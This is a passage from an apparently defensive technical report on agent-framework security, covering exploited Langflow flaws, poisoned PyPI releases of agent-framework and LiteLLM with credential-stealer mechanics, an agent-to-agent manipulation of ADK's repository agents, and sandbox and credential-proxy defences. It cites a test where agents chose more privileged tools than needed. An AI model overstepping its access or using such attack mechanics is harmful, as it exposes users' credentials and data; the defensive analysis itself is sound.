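The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and many companies fix those first. Reiter and colleagues compare this catalogue with VulnCheck's list. By 11 August 2026, VulnCheck had listed 12 exploited Langflow flaws, 11 of them added that year, while CISA had listed six.

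CVE-2026-33017 was among the six. CISA added it to its catalogue on 25 March, six days after VulnCheck listed it and well after the first attacks on Sysdig's decoys. CISA added CVE-2026-0770 more than five months after VulnCheck did, but both added CVE-2026-9198 on the same day. According to VulnCheck's August table, CISA still had not added CVE-2026-5027 two months after VulnCheck had confirmed attacks, so a team that waited for CISA's listing before securing its server would still have been exposed.

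VulnCheck's table was soon incomplete. SecurityWeek reported attacks through CVE-2026-0768, which is not among the 12 and lets an attacker run code with full administrator rights. VulnCheck's canaries in the UK had recorded over 360 attempts, many of them aimed at finding secret keys. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws and passes them to vendors, had received this report in July 2025, and the flaw became public in January 2026. Attackers also return to old flaws. VulnCheck did not add CVE-2024-37014 until August 2026.

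### Demonstrations and real attacks compared

| Flaw | What researchers or advisories describe | Reported attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, PDF reader | Flaw in the parser, presented at Black Hat | None |
| CrewAI, JSON loader (CVE-2026-2285) | Reading files on the server | None |
| CrewAI, web addresses (CVE-2026-2286, CVE-2026-62240) | Fetching internal pages | None |
| LangChain, prompt loader (CVE-2026-34070) | Reading files on the server | None |
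| ADK, development assistant | Running code, presented at Black Hat | None |
| ADK, builder (CVE-2026-4810) | Running code | None; not on CISA's list in April 2026 |
| ADK, builder (CVE-2026-79707) | Reading files on the server | None |
| AutoGen Studio, AutoJack | Starting a program on a test machine | None as of June 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Running code | Decoys within 20 hours; on CISA's list |
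| Langflow, CVE-2026-5027 | Writing files, leading to running code | Break-in on a decoy; not on CISA's list by mid-August 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Running code | Break-in on a decoy; on CISA's list |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-0769 | Running code | Break-in on a decoy; not on CISA's list by mid-August 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-0768 | Running code | Over 360 attempts on decoys |
| Langflow, eight other flaws on VulnCheck's list | Various, including running code and leaking data | All eight, according to VulnCheck; four on CISA's list |

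The Executive Brief's headline *Langflow, LangGraph, LangChain get exploited via basic bugs* blurs this difference by grouping the three together. The documented attacks were on Langflow, and most of them hit decoys. The Stack does report that attackers have breached Langflow servers through CVE-2026-33017 and CVE-2025-34291, but no source gives a number of victims.

Langflow is suited to mass attacks because attackers can find its servers by scanning the internet and, with several of these flaws, break in without an account. To use CrewAI's PDF flaw, by contrast, an attacker would have to find a company whose agent opens documents from strangers and guess which framework the agent runs on. That may be worth the effort for an attacker targeting a bank, but not for one who wants to mine cryptocurrency.

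The empty rows in the table are only weak evidence that no attacks took place. VulnCheck, Sysdig and TrendAI caught the attacks on Langflow because they had put Langflow decoys online. None of them describes a similar experiment with a CrewAI agent that reads PDFs, and a company whose agent was attacked through a PDF might see only a crashed process and a damaged receipt.

ADK's flaws are the most similar to Langflow's among those with no reported attacks. Like Langflow, an old ADK agent deployed to the cloud could be a public server that ran code for anyone. In April, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-4810* (2026) listed an EPSS probability below 1%. EPSS is a statistical forecast of whether attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. This forecast dates from the time of disclosure, so it is little help in judging the risk to agents that nobody has redeployed since.

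## Poisoned releases and the dependency tree

The usual remedy for the flaws in LangGraph, Semantic Kernel and ADK is to install the repaired version as soon as possible. On 17 November 2026, updating quickly put users of Microsoft Agent Framework at risk. An attacker had published a version on PyPI, under the framework's real name, containing a program that steals passwords and keys. It was the newest version for about 40 minutes.

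A poisoned release contains code that an attacker wrote, whereas a vulnerability is a mistake in code that the maintainers meant to publish. An attacker has to be able to reach a vulnerability to exploit it, so a LangGraph application that never lets outsiders choose a search filter is safe from the SQLite flaw. A poisoned release needs no prompt injection or unusual set-up to work, and the teams that upgrade fastest install it first. Upgrading fixes a vulnerability, but it doesn't recover keys that a poisoned release has already sent to the attacker.

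### From repository to installed package

Maintainers keep a framework's source code in a repository, usually on GitHub. Automated jobs in a build system, often called continuous integration (CI), test the code and turn it into package files. A job or a maintainer then uploads the files to a registry such as PyPI, and a developer's installer downloads them along with every package the framework depends on. At each step, anyone with the right credentials can change what the developer receives.

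The table includes two attacks on LiteLLM, a library for calling models from many companies, and one on AsyncAPI, a project outside the agent field that publishes npm packages.

| Step | Whose credentials count | Where this step failed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Maintainers' GitHub accounts and tokens, and those of automated agents | LiteLLM in October; ADK, in a researchers' demonstration |
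| Build system | The build job's permissions and stored secrets | AsyncAPI in July; LiteLLM in October |
| Registry | Any account or token that may upload to the project | LiteLLM in March; probably agent-framework in November |
| Installation | The installer trusts the registry, and the new code gets the machine's own credentials | Every poisoned release |

Outsiders can legitimately start some build jobs, because anyone can propose a change to a public project through a pull request and many projects run automatic jobs on each proposal. Microsoft (2026) traced the AsyncAPI attack to one such job, which built a preview of the documentation. The job ran with the project's own permissions but used files from the attacker's proposal. It started about two minutes after the attacker committed the change, which did not have to be merged first.

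### Two malicious versions in 33 minutes

The `agent-framework` package is a meta-package with almost no code of its own. It lets a developer install all the framework's parts with one command. Microsoft published version 1.26.0 on 12 November, and five days later an attacker published two more versions. The upload and detection times below come from *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026), a post by SafeDep, a company that scans new packages for malware. The quarantine times come from StepSecurity, another security company, as relayed in KIberblick's *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (2026).

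| Time on 17 November (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:35 | The attacker publishes version 1.26.1 |
| 20:57 | A scanner flags it as malicious |
| 21:06 | PyPI quarantines it |
| 21:08 | The attacker publishes version 1.26.2 |
| 21:12 | The same scanner flags the new version |
| 21:16 | PyPI quarantines it |

Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the end of the window slightly later, at about 21:20. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a post for the security company Wiz, confirms only that both versions were gone by 21:30. A team checking its build logs should use the widest window.

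According to *agent-framework compromised*, Endor Labs' scanner detected each version within three minutes of publication. If so, version 1.26.1 stayed available for almost half an hour after it was detected. Removing it didn't end the attack, because the attacker could still upload new versions. Version 1.26.2 contained nearly the same program under different file names, so a team that searched only for the names from 1.26.1 would have missed it.

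### Why it ran in programs that never used the framework

When Python starts, it reads the `.pth` files in `site-packages`, the folder for installed packages. These files normally list extra folders to search for modules, but Python also runs any line in them that begins with `import`. Each malicious version added a `.pth` file with one such line, which loaded the credential stealer.

The stealer therefore ran whenever someone started Python in that environment, perhaps to run a test or an unrelated application. If the shop had installed `agent-framework` months earlier for an experiment and forgotten about it, a routine rebuild on the evening of 17 November could still have exposed the shop's payment key.

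Developers had little chance of noticing the stealer. It suppressed its own errors and moved into a separate process, so the program they had launched ran without delay. The malicious versions still required the genuine 1.26.0 core, so agents kept working.

The same mechanism makes cleaning up by hand risky. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*, a digest of other companies' findings, relays a warning from the security company JFrog that `pip uninstall` starts Python and so runs the stealer again. Investigators can instead search the disk from outside Python for `agent_framework_meta.pth` (version 1.26.1) and `af_runtime_diag.pth` (version 1.26.2). Microsoft advises discarding any affected environment, rebuilding it from a clean image and replacing every credential it could reach (Taylor, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, 2026).

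### What the stealer collected

The stealer copied environment variables whose names contained words such as `TOKEN`, `SECRET` or `OPENAI`, and looked for similar values in up to 300 other running processes. It also read up to 60 files where developer tools store credentials, including those for Azure, Git and Docker. Version 1.26.2 raised the file limit to 80.

The stealer then tried to obtain new credentials. A program running in a cloud service can often request a temporary token instead of relying on a password stored on the machine. According to Read, the stealer requested tokens for 12 Azure resources, including Key Vault, where companies keep other secrets. Version 1.26.2 also requested tokens from GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. If a company has configured its Azure account to trust a GitHub build job, an attacker can exchange such a token for access to Azure.

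Some of these requests probably failed. KBY Technologies reports that JFrog found the request to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, was malformed. An access token already in a job's environment variables could still have leaked. According to KIberblick, Wiz warns that stolen Azure tokens can work for up to 24 hours and that deleting the trust between GitHub and Azure doesn't cancel tokens already issued.

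### How many machines ran it

SafeDep puts the package's downloads at about 192,000 a month, and Read puts them at about 41,000 a week, a small fraction of LangGraph's total. Both figures understate how many people use Microsoft's framework, because developers can install `agent-framework-core` without the meta-package.

If downloads were spread evenly over the week, PyPI would have served about 160 in the 39 minutes when it offered a malicious version. The real number could be higher, since 20:35 UTC is mid-afternoon in New York, when many developers are working. It could also be lower, because teams that had pinned version 1.26.0 didn't receive the new ones. Malware scanners must have made some of the downloads.

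The data that reached the attacker gives a better idea of the harm, and it probably came from fewer than 50 machines. The stealer sent its data to the free tier of webhook.site, a service for inspecting test requests, and Read confirmed that it captured at most 50 requests. One machine could send several, since the stealer ran every time Python started. JFrog also found the address returning rate-limit errors, so the stealer may have run on other machines without the attacker getting anything. But a single captured request could contain working keys to a company's cloud account.

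### How the attacker could publish

Microsoft hasn't explained this. Eight days after the attack, Taylor, a product architect there, wrote that someone had uploaded both versions without authorization, that the malicious code was never in the repository, and that the framework's other Python packages were unaffected, but he gave no cause.

The attacker probably skipped Microsoft's build system and uploaded directly to PyPI. Released versions usually have a label, called a tag, in the repository, but 1.26.1 has none. Genuine releases also come as two files, a ready-to-install "wheel" and an archive of the source, but the attacker uploaded only a wheel. According to KIberblick, Aikido found signs that someone had unpacked the genuine wheel, edited it by hand and repacked it.

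The best lead is a PyPI account, `vibiret`, created on the day of the attack. SafeDep found it listed as a maintainer of `agent-framework` and five related packages, and on 18 November it still had access to all six. PyPI doesn't publish who uploaded a file, so the account's role in the attack is an inference from its creation date. It is also unclear who gave the account access. The Register suggested that someone had broken into an administrator account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation, but as of 22 November KBY Technologies knew of no confirmation.

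Microsoft took the framework's repository offline and told The Register that it had "made some repositories private while we investigate malicious content". On 1 December, Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported that there was still no date for reopening it. If the malicious code was never in the repository, the long closure suggests that Microsoft isn't sure what else the attacker could reach.

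This was Microsoft's second such incident on PyPI in six months. In May, an attacker uploaded three malicious versions of `durabletask`, a package for long-running tasks on Azure, within 35 minutes. StepSecurity found that the attacker had used the package's real publishing credentials and bypassed its build pipeline. Nobody has linked the two attacks.

### One framework's dependency tree

Taylor advises unaffected teams to fix the version at `agent-framework==1.26.0`, or else to fix the exact versions of the sub-packages they need. SafeDep found that the first option leaves a gap. Version 1.26.0 requires the core package at exactly 1.26.0, but the core's optional `all` group, which the meta-package asks for, accepts a range of versions for some other parts. The relevant branch of the tree looks like this:

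```
agent-framework ==1.26.0
  agent-framework-core ==1.26.0
    agent-framework-openai   any release below 2.0
    agent-framework-purview  any release below 2.0
    agent-framework-redis    any release below 2.0
    agent-framework-tools    any release below 2.0
```

A developer who writes one line therefore gets at least six packages, only two of which are pinned to fixed versions. The suspicious account could publish to five of the six, all but the core. If it had released a malicious `agent-framework-redis`, a team newly installing the framework with Taylor's recommended line would have received it. This hadn't happened by 18 November, when none of the four unpinned packages had a release later than 12 November. Taylor's post doesn't mention the account.

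To close the gap, a team needs a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package in the tree, including those nobody on the team chose. Larger trees have more of these packages, often from more organisations. The shop's developers can review the packages they named themselves, but they also depend on strangers to keep their passwords and build jobs secure.

### How LiteLLM reached projects that never chose it

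LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 model interfaces in one format. The author of an agent library can use it instead of writing a separate connection for each provider, and every agent built on that library then installs LiteLLM too, even if the agent's own list of requirements doesn't mention it. If the library accepts any recent version of LiteLLM, the installer fetches the newest one.

LiteLLM can also run as a proxy, a shared server through which a company's programs reach their models. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a post on a Korean forum for users of the machine-learning library PyTorch, points out that the proxy stores the keys for all those providers in one database. An attacker who breaks into that server gets every key.

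The forum post *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) also summarizes the PyPI security team's report on the March attack. The attackers stole an API token through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM depended on, and used it to upload malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. An agent could therefore be harmed through a chain of two packages that its developer never chose. Anyone reviewing the agent's installed packages would have found LiteLLM but not Trivy, which LiteLLM's users don't install.

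In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases "may have exposed" credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. The headline omits the "may". Exposure also doesn't mean that anyone used the credentials.

### The rebuilt pipeline that published malware

After March, LiteLLM separated its release repository from its main one and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which gives a particular build job an upload token that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent token to steal. On 21 October, the new pipeline nevertheless published malware as LiteLLM 1.107.0.

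The cause dated from May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool that the company used to run AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). In October an attacker used the key to get into the tool. The company's investigation, described in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), traced three stolen GitHub tokens to that key.

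Arghire reported in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it. Requiring a second person to approve each release presumably couldn't help, because the attacker could act as more than one person. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, relays LiteLLM's report that the attacker's last step was to point the official pipeline at a lookalike repository, whose contents the pipeline built, signed and published.

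The malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Like the stealer in `agent-framework`, it used a `.pth` file to run every time Python started. Several of LiteLLM's Docker images (ready-made copies of the server), including those labelled `latest` and `main-stable`, were also malicious until 14:20. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) lists passwords saved in browsers and the provider keys in the proxy's database among the targets.

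Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Martin writes that the attack probably hit "tens of thousands of users", though download counts include automated builds. About four and a half hours after uploading the package, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon Web Services credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

### Agents that maintain ADK's repository

Google uses AI agents for some of the work on ADK's Python repository. In August 2026 the security company Pillar Security showed that attackers could manipulate these agents to gain unauthorised permissions. The attackers could then read credentials and tamper with pull requests, according to *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. After the demonstration, Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and patched the flaws.

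The title calls this an agent-to-agent attack. That probably means an outsider's text steered an agent with few permissions, and that agent's output then steered another with more. The shop's email and refund agents carry the same risk. A maintainer would recognise a strange request from an outsider, but an agent may act on the same request if it comes from another agent.

The OECD's short, AI-written summary doesn't establish how far an attacker could have gone. It mentions no poisoned release of ADK, and an attacker who can alter a pull request can't necessarily publish a release. But the October attack on LiteLLM also began with a tool for running agents, and it reached PyPI. A project that gives agents access to its repository should treat the agents' credentials as part of its release process.

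### What would have stopped these attacks

The table assumes that each defence was in place before the attack.

| Defence | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | agent-framework, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with exact versions and hashes | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| Waiting one day before installing | Protects if PyPI removes the release within a day | Protects | Protects |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Leave no permanent token to steal | Failed | Unclear, because the cause is unknown |
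| Signed provenance that the installer checks | Protects if genuine releases are signed | Failed | Would have protected, but Microsoft didn't sign genuine releases |

Pinning exact versions is the most dependable of these for people who install a framework. A build that specifies `agent-framework>=1.26` installs the newest release, while one that specifies 1.26.0 won't install 1.26.1. Checking a file's hash, a fingerprint of its exact contents, also protects against someone changing the file itself, for instance on a company's internal mirror.

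But teams have to update a lockfile sometimes, and anyone who does so during an attack records the malicious version and its hash as correct. Many teams use a program that proposes updates automatically, and Taylor lists merging such a proposal among the ways a team could have received the stealer. Docker labels such as `main-stable` look like fixed versions, but the publisher can move them to a new image at any time. On 21 October, a server that always started from `main-stable` could have received malware without any change to its configuration.

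Short-lived credentials protect against theft of a stored token, which is how the attackers got into LiteLLM in March. They don't help if an attacker controls the build job that is entitled to request a token, as in October. They might not have helped Microsoft either. If the new maintainer account uploaded the malicious versions, the attacker already had a legitimate way to publish, and a safer build job would have made no difference unless PyPI refused uploads from anywhere else. The stealer's requests to Azure and GitHub also show that malware running inside a job can request a token and use it, even if the token lasts only an hour.

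Signed provenance is a statement, signed by the build system, of where a package came from. If Microsoft had signed all its releases, installers could have required a signature and refused 1.26.1. But SafeDep found no such statement for the genuine 1.26.0 either, so users couldn't use provenance to tell Microsoft's uploads from the attacker's. LiteLLM's October release did have a valid signature, because LiteLLM's real pipeline had made it. The signature proved which pipeline built the package, but not that the code was LiteLLM's. A stricter check of the source repository's name might have caught the lookalike, if the pipeline recorded that name.

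A simpler check would have caught the malicious versions of both Microsoft packages. None of them had a matching release in Microsoft's repositories, and anyone could have compared the package versions with the releases while the repositories were public. An installer could refuse a new version until it finds a matching release, but this would also block new versions from projects that are careless about labelling their releases.

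All these measures reduce the chance of installing a poisoned release. Separating credentials, so that a test job can't read the payment key, limits the harm if one is installed anyway.

### Waiting against patching fast

A waiting period of even one day would have kept out both `agent-framework` versions and LiteLLM 1.107.0, which were all gone within two hours. Delaying an ordinary feature release by a day does almost no harm, and tools that propose updates, such as Dependabot and Renovate, can apply the waiting period automatically.

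Delaying updates is harder to justify for security fixes. Attackers reached Sysdig's Langflow decoys within 20 hours of the flaw becoming public, so a team that waited a week to install every release would have left its server exposed for most of that week. But exempting security fixes from the wait gives attackers a reason to describe their malware as a security fix. An attacker who controls a project's repositories, as LiteLLM's attacker did, could write convincing release notes.

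How long a team waits to install a fix should depend on who can reach the flaw. A public Langflow server with a known vulnerability needs the fix the same day, and taking the server offline for a few hours is safer than running the old version or installing a new one that nobody has examined. The shop's LangGraph agent, on an internal server with no history search, can wait several days for the SQLite fix. A team can often block the attack while it waits, for example by restricting a search page to a fixed list of fields.

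Even urgent fixes can usually wait an hour or two, which would have been long enough to avoid the malicious versions of `agent-framework`. In that time someone can check that an advisory from outside the project names the new version, and look for file changes that the fix doesn't need, such as a new Python startup file in a repair to a search filter.

Waiting to install a new release can protect a team even if nobody else installs it first. In November, scanning companies found the malware by examining the package files, and they would have done so even if every customer had waited. But the stealer was easy to find because it used a known trick and sent its data to a public testing service. Malware that hid its purpose better, or did nothing suspicious for a month, could pass the scanners and go undetected for longer than a team would be willing to wait.

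## Limiting what a compromised framework can reach

Patching removes known flaws, and scanning can catch malicious releases, but neither helps against a flaw or a release that nobody has noticed yet. Tal told Claroty that teams should assume an injection will happen and "budget for that world". Once an attacker's commands run inside the framework, the damage depends on what the framework's process can reach, most of which the team decides when it sets up the server.

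### What lies within reach

Suppose the shop runs a simpler support agent that answers questions and updates delivery addresses, but leaves refunds to staff. The agent is one Python process on a rented cloud server. It has a key for the model, a login for the customer database and the password for the support email account. The database lists 10,000 customers, and a local file contains one saved conversation for each. Two unrelated programs run on the same server, and five other internal systems, such as the stock system, accept connections from that server.

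An operating system grants permissions to a whole process, not to each library inside it, so the checkpoint loader, the PDF reader and the shop's own functions all have the same access. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* describes the same problem in desktop agents. In those agents, even the component that checks permissions runs with the same privileges as the parser, so no internal boundary contains a fault in either.

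An attacker who runs code in the shop's process, for instance through a forged checkpoint, can copy all three credentials and all 10,000 conversations. The database login lets them read or change every customer's record. The email account may give them access to other services, because anyone who can read the inbox can reset the password of any service registered to that address. The attacker can also probe the five internal systems and request temporary credentials from the cloud's metadata service. If a vendor served many shops from this process, the attacker would have the other shops' data too.

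The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other security agencies, describes a similar hypothetical case. An attacker compromises a scheduling component in a support agent, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because the agents are poorly isolated from each other. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, which would rule out most support agents that can look up a customer.

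### Where to put the sandbox

Harrison Chase, LangChain's chief executive, describes two designs in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (2026). A team can run the agent on its own server and send only the code the model writes to a sandbox, or it can run the whole agent inside a sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* uses the first design. The developer's application runs the loop, calls the model, handles approvals and keeps the saved state, while commands and file edits happen in the sandbox.

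A tool-only sandbox works well against hostile programs written by the model, like those that PALChain ran. The keys stay outside the sandbox, and a crash inside it doesn't lose the conversation. But it doesn't help when the flaw is in the framework. When LangGraph reloads a forged checkpoint, the loader calls the attacker's function in the process that holds the keys. The model hasn't called a tool, so the sandbox may not be running. Semantic Kernel's hotel search started with a tool call, but the framework evaluated the filter in its own process, so a sandbox for the model's code wouldn't have helped.

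File readers can run in the framework's own process or in a sandbox. If the framework opens a customer's PDF receipt itself, an attacker who exploits the parser gains control of the framework's process. Sending the PDF to a sandbox and taking back only the text limits the attacker to a sandbox containing that one receipt.

Putting the whole agent in a sandbox protects the two other programs on the shop's server, but the agent's credentials usually go inside with it. Chase points out that the agent needs the model key in the sandbox to work. Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, quoted in the same post, adds that no part of the agent can then have more privileges than its command-line tool. For example, if the agent is allowed to fetch web pages, any program the model writes can fetch them too.

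A sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a correctly isolated process can still carry out an unauthorised, destructive operation. In the shop, for example, the agent could use a valid login to delete every customer record. The sandbox's boundary can fail too, as Porat and Tal showed when they read other tenants' secrets on Cloudflare's servers. A team that wants protection from both framework flaws and hostile generated code should run the framework in one sandbox and the generated code in another, and keep important keys out of both.

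### Keys the framework never holds

A credential proxy is a separate program that holds the keys. The framework sends it a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. *Caging the Agents* (2026), about agents in healthcare, puts a proxy in its own container beside each agent. An audit had found the agents' keys scattered across shell start-up files, `.env` files and configuration files that any user could read.

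Anthropic made a similar change to its hosted agents. They originally ran in a single container, where a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. A vault now stores the tokens for customers' tools, and a proxy fetches them for each call. The code that runs the agent loop never receives the tokens, so a flaw in that code wouldn't expose them directly.

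The proxy needs its own container or user account. The stealer in Microsoft's package read environment variables from other processes, so it could have taken the keys from a proxy running beside the agent under the same account. The proxy also puts the keys in one place, as LiteLLM's proxy does. If it installs the same packages as the agent, one poisoned release can compromise both.

The proxy should determine where each request goes. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide for the security company Sophos, McKerchar warns that an attacker can point a general-purpose proxy at their own server and receive the key with the request. McKerchar recommends letting the agent choose only a named operation and its parameters, while the proxy builds the request. Developers then have to define every operation in advance, and McKerchar found no project that provides all of this ready-made.

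Short-lived credentials stop working soon after a thief copies them, but code still running on the server can request new ones, as the stealer tried to do. *AI Identity* (2026) describes SPIRE, which checks a program's user account and container image before issuing it an identity, so another program on the same machine can't get one just by asking. An attacker's code inside the framework's process would pass this check, because the request would come from the right process.

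Not issuing a credential at all is safer still. As *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues, nobody can misuse a credential the agent never received, however capable the agent is. The shop's agent has to send replies but doesn't need to read the inbox, so the shop could give it a send-only service instead of the email password.

### Limits on outbound connections

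Read found that the stealer in Microsoft's package sent its data to one fixed address and had no fallback. If the shop's server could connect only to the model provider, the database and the mail service, the stealer would have collected the keys but failed to send them. The same rule can block access to the five internal systems and the metadata service. It is harder to apply on build machines and developers' laptops, which must download packages from many places.

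Someone also has to keep the list of permitted destinations up to date. O'Reilly describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's agents that researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. Salesforce's list of trusted domains included one that had expired. The researchers registered it for about five dollars and used it to receive customer data.

An attacker can also send stolen data through permitted services, for example by emailing customer records from the support account or putting them in the agent's next chat reply. Strict lists of permitted destinations are also impractical for research agents that have to browse the web, whereas the shop's agent needs only three destinations.

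### One customer at a time

If each conversation has its own store, and a process that can open only that store, a forged checkpoint exposes only one customer's history. Separate tables or files add little protection if a single process can open them all. Staff tools need the same limit to contain flaws like the one in Microsoft Agent Framework. When an employee rewinds a conversation, the operation should have access only to that conversation, not to everything the employee can open.

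A read-only database login stops an attacker from redirecting parcels or deleting records, but not from stealing data. The framework also needs write access somewhere to save its checkpoints. The six agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to their own logs, which would have helped on the Langflow decoy where an intruder switched off the audit log.

### Counting the shop's losses

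Each row of this table adds one control to those in the rows above it. The counts apply when the attacker's code is already running in the framework's process and the new control works.

| Control added | Credentials to copy | Customer records the attacker can read / change | Conversations to read | Other programs and systems in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10,000 / 10,000 | 10,000 | 7 |
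| Tools in a separate sandbox | 3 | 10,000 / 10,000 | 10,000 | 7 |
| Whole framework in its own virtual machine | 3 | 10,000 / 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Credentials in an outside proxy | 0 | 10,000 / 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Outbound limits | 0 | 10,000 / 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| A store and process for each customer | 0 | 10,000 / 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Read-only database login | 0 | 10,000 / 0 | 1 | 0 |
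| Lookups tied to the customer's login | 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 | 0 |

The proxy prevents the attacker from stealing the database login, but the attacker can still send queries through the proxy for as long as their code runs. The attacker can read fewer records only if the proxy limits lookups to one customer. The shop's web server, which runs on a different machine, could sign a short statement identifying the logged-in customer. The proxy would check the signature and return only that customer's record. Code in the framework's process can't forge the signature, but if one process served everybody, an attacker could collect the statement of each customer who wrote in until someone noticed.

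Even with every control in place, the attacker can spend the shop's money on model calls and send email in its name. The proxy can cap the number of calls and send mail only to the address on file for the logged-in customer. The read-only login also prevents the agent from updating delivery addresses. The shop could hand that job back to staff or add an operation to the proxy that changes one customer's address and nothing else.

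### Controls against four kinds of failure

In this table, "prevents" means the attacker's code never runs in the framework's process. "Limits" means the code may run there but can do less, or fewer attacks manage to run code there.

| Control | Unsafe state loading | Hostile tool arguments | Vulnerable file reader | Poisoned release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools in a separate sandbox | Does nothing | Prevents, if the code that uses the argument runs in the sandbox | Prevents, if the reader runs in the sandbox | Does nothing |
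| Whole framework in a sandbox | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits on the server; does nothing on an unprotected build machine |
| Short-lived credentials outside the process | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits, unless the proxy installs the same release |
| Outbound network limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| A store and process for each customer | Limits | Limits | Limits | Does nothing, because every process runs the release |
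| Read-only access | Limits changes, not theft | Limits changes, not theft | Limits changes, not theft | Limits changes, not theft |
| Prompt filters and safer models | Limits, if the data passes through the model | Limits | Does nothing if opening the file is enough | Does nothing |

The column on tool arguments covers only arguments that the framework ends up running as code, not well-formed requests for another customer's data.

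### What isolation costs

Strong isolation slows an agent only slightly, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in one virtual machine and the program that holds its keys and checks its file and network access in another, with hardware keeping the two apart. This is meant to keep the keys safe even if an attacker controls the agent's whole operating system. Over 12 tasks, each run six times, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Local work such as running commands took a third longer, but model calls made up over 70% of the total time. A tamper-proof log added another 4%.

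The comparison agent already ran in a protected virtual machine, so the 7% is the overhead of adding a second one. The prototype ran on a development board that stands in for hardware not yet available. The design doesn't cover misuse of services the agent is allowed to use, so an attacker who compromised the shop's agent could still query the customer database.

Other measurements of delay vary with what the researchers isolated. *AgenTEE* (2026) reports less than 5.15% extra delay for hardware-backed isolation of an agent and a small model on one device. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, cites under 30% extra delay on most queries for IsolateGPT, which keeps third-party components apart.

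Starting a sandbox can cause more delay than running one. According to *SpecBox* (2026), starting a new sandbox can delay each tool call by seconds, while the Python script that *Sandlock* (2026) uses as an example takes only 50 milliseconds. Separating the agent loop from the container can also shorten waits. When Anthropic did this, sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might never use. The median wait for the first piece of a reply fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%.

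Isolating each customer's process rarely takes too much memory. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each sandbox used about 200 MB at peak, and 512 running at once used 5% of a large server's memory. If a framework process needed about as much, the shop could run a separate one for each of 50 simultaneous customers in a total of 10 GB. But *TideSand* (2026) notes that sandbox prices have stayed fairly flat over the past year while the price of equally capable models has fallen sharply, so isolation is becoming a larger share of the total cost.

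Researchers have measured the drawbacks of these restrictions better than the protection they provide. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says the field has no agreed way to evaluate restrictions on agents' access, and that tests should count wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. The review of coding agents cites one sandbox that intercepted every high-risk command in its developers' own evaluation. None of these figures comes from an attack on a framework's state loader.

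### Prompt filters and safer models

A filter or a well-trained model can stop some attacks before they reach the framework's code. This helps against flaws like LangGrinch, which attackers usually exploit by steering the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* describes classifiers that look for attacks in a model's input, output and internal activity, but advises against relying on detection alone. McKerchar cites a test in which human attackers got past all 12 of the prompt injection defences tested.

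Models also don't reliably limit their own access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of them chose a more privileged tool over a sufficient, less privileged one in over 30% of cases. If the shop gives its agent both a tool that reads one order and a tool that queries the whole database, it can't count on the model to pick the narrower one.

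Once an attacker's code is running, a filter or a safer model can't restrain it, and rules written in ordinary code can fail too. O'Reilly recommends checking every proposed action against fixed limits, such as a maximum invoice of $50,000, which hold even if an attacker has fooled the model. But if the check runs in the framework's process, the attacker's code can skip it, so the check has to run in the proxy or in the service that carries out the action.

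## How a fix reaches homegrown and commercial agents

Containment limits the harm a flaw can do before anyone fixes it. Once the maintainers write a fix, it still has to reach every server that runs the faulty code, and companies need to hear about it before they can install it.

### From a private report to a restarted server

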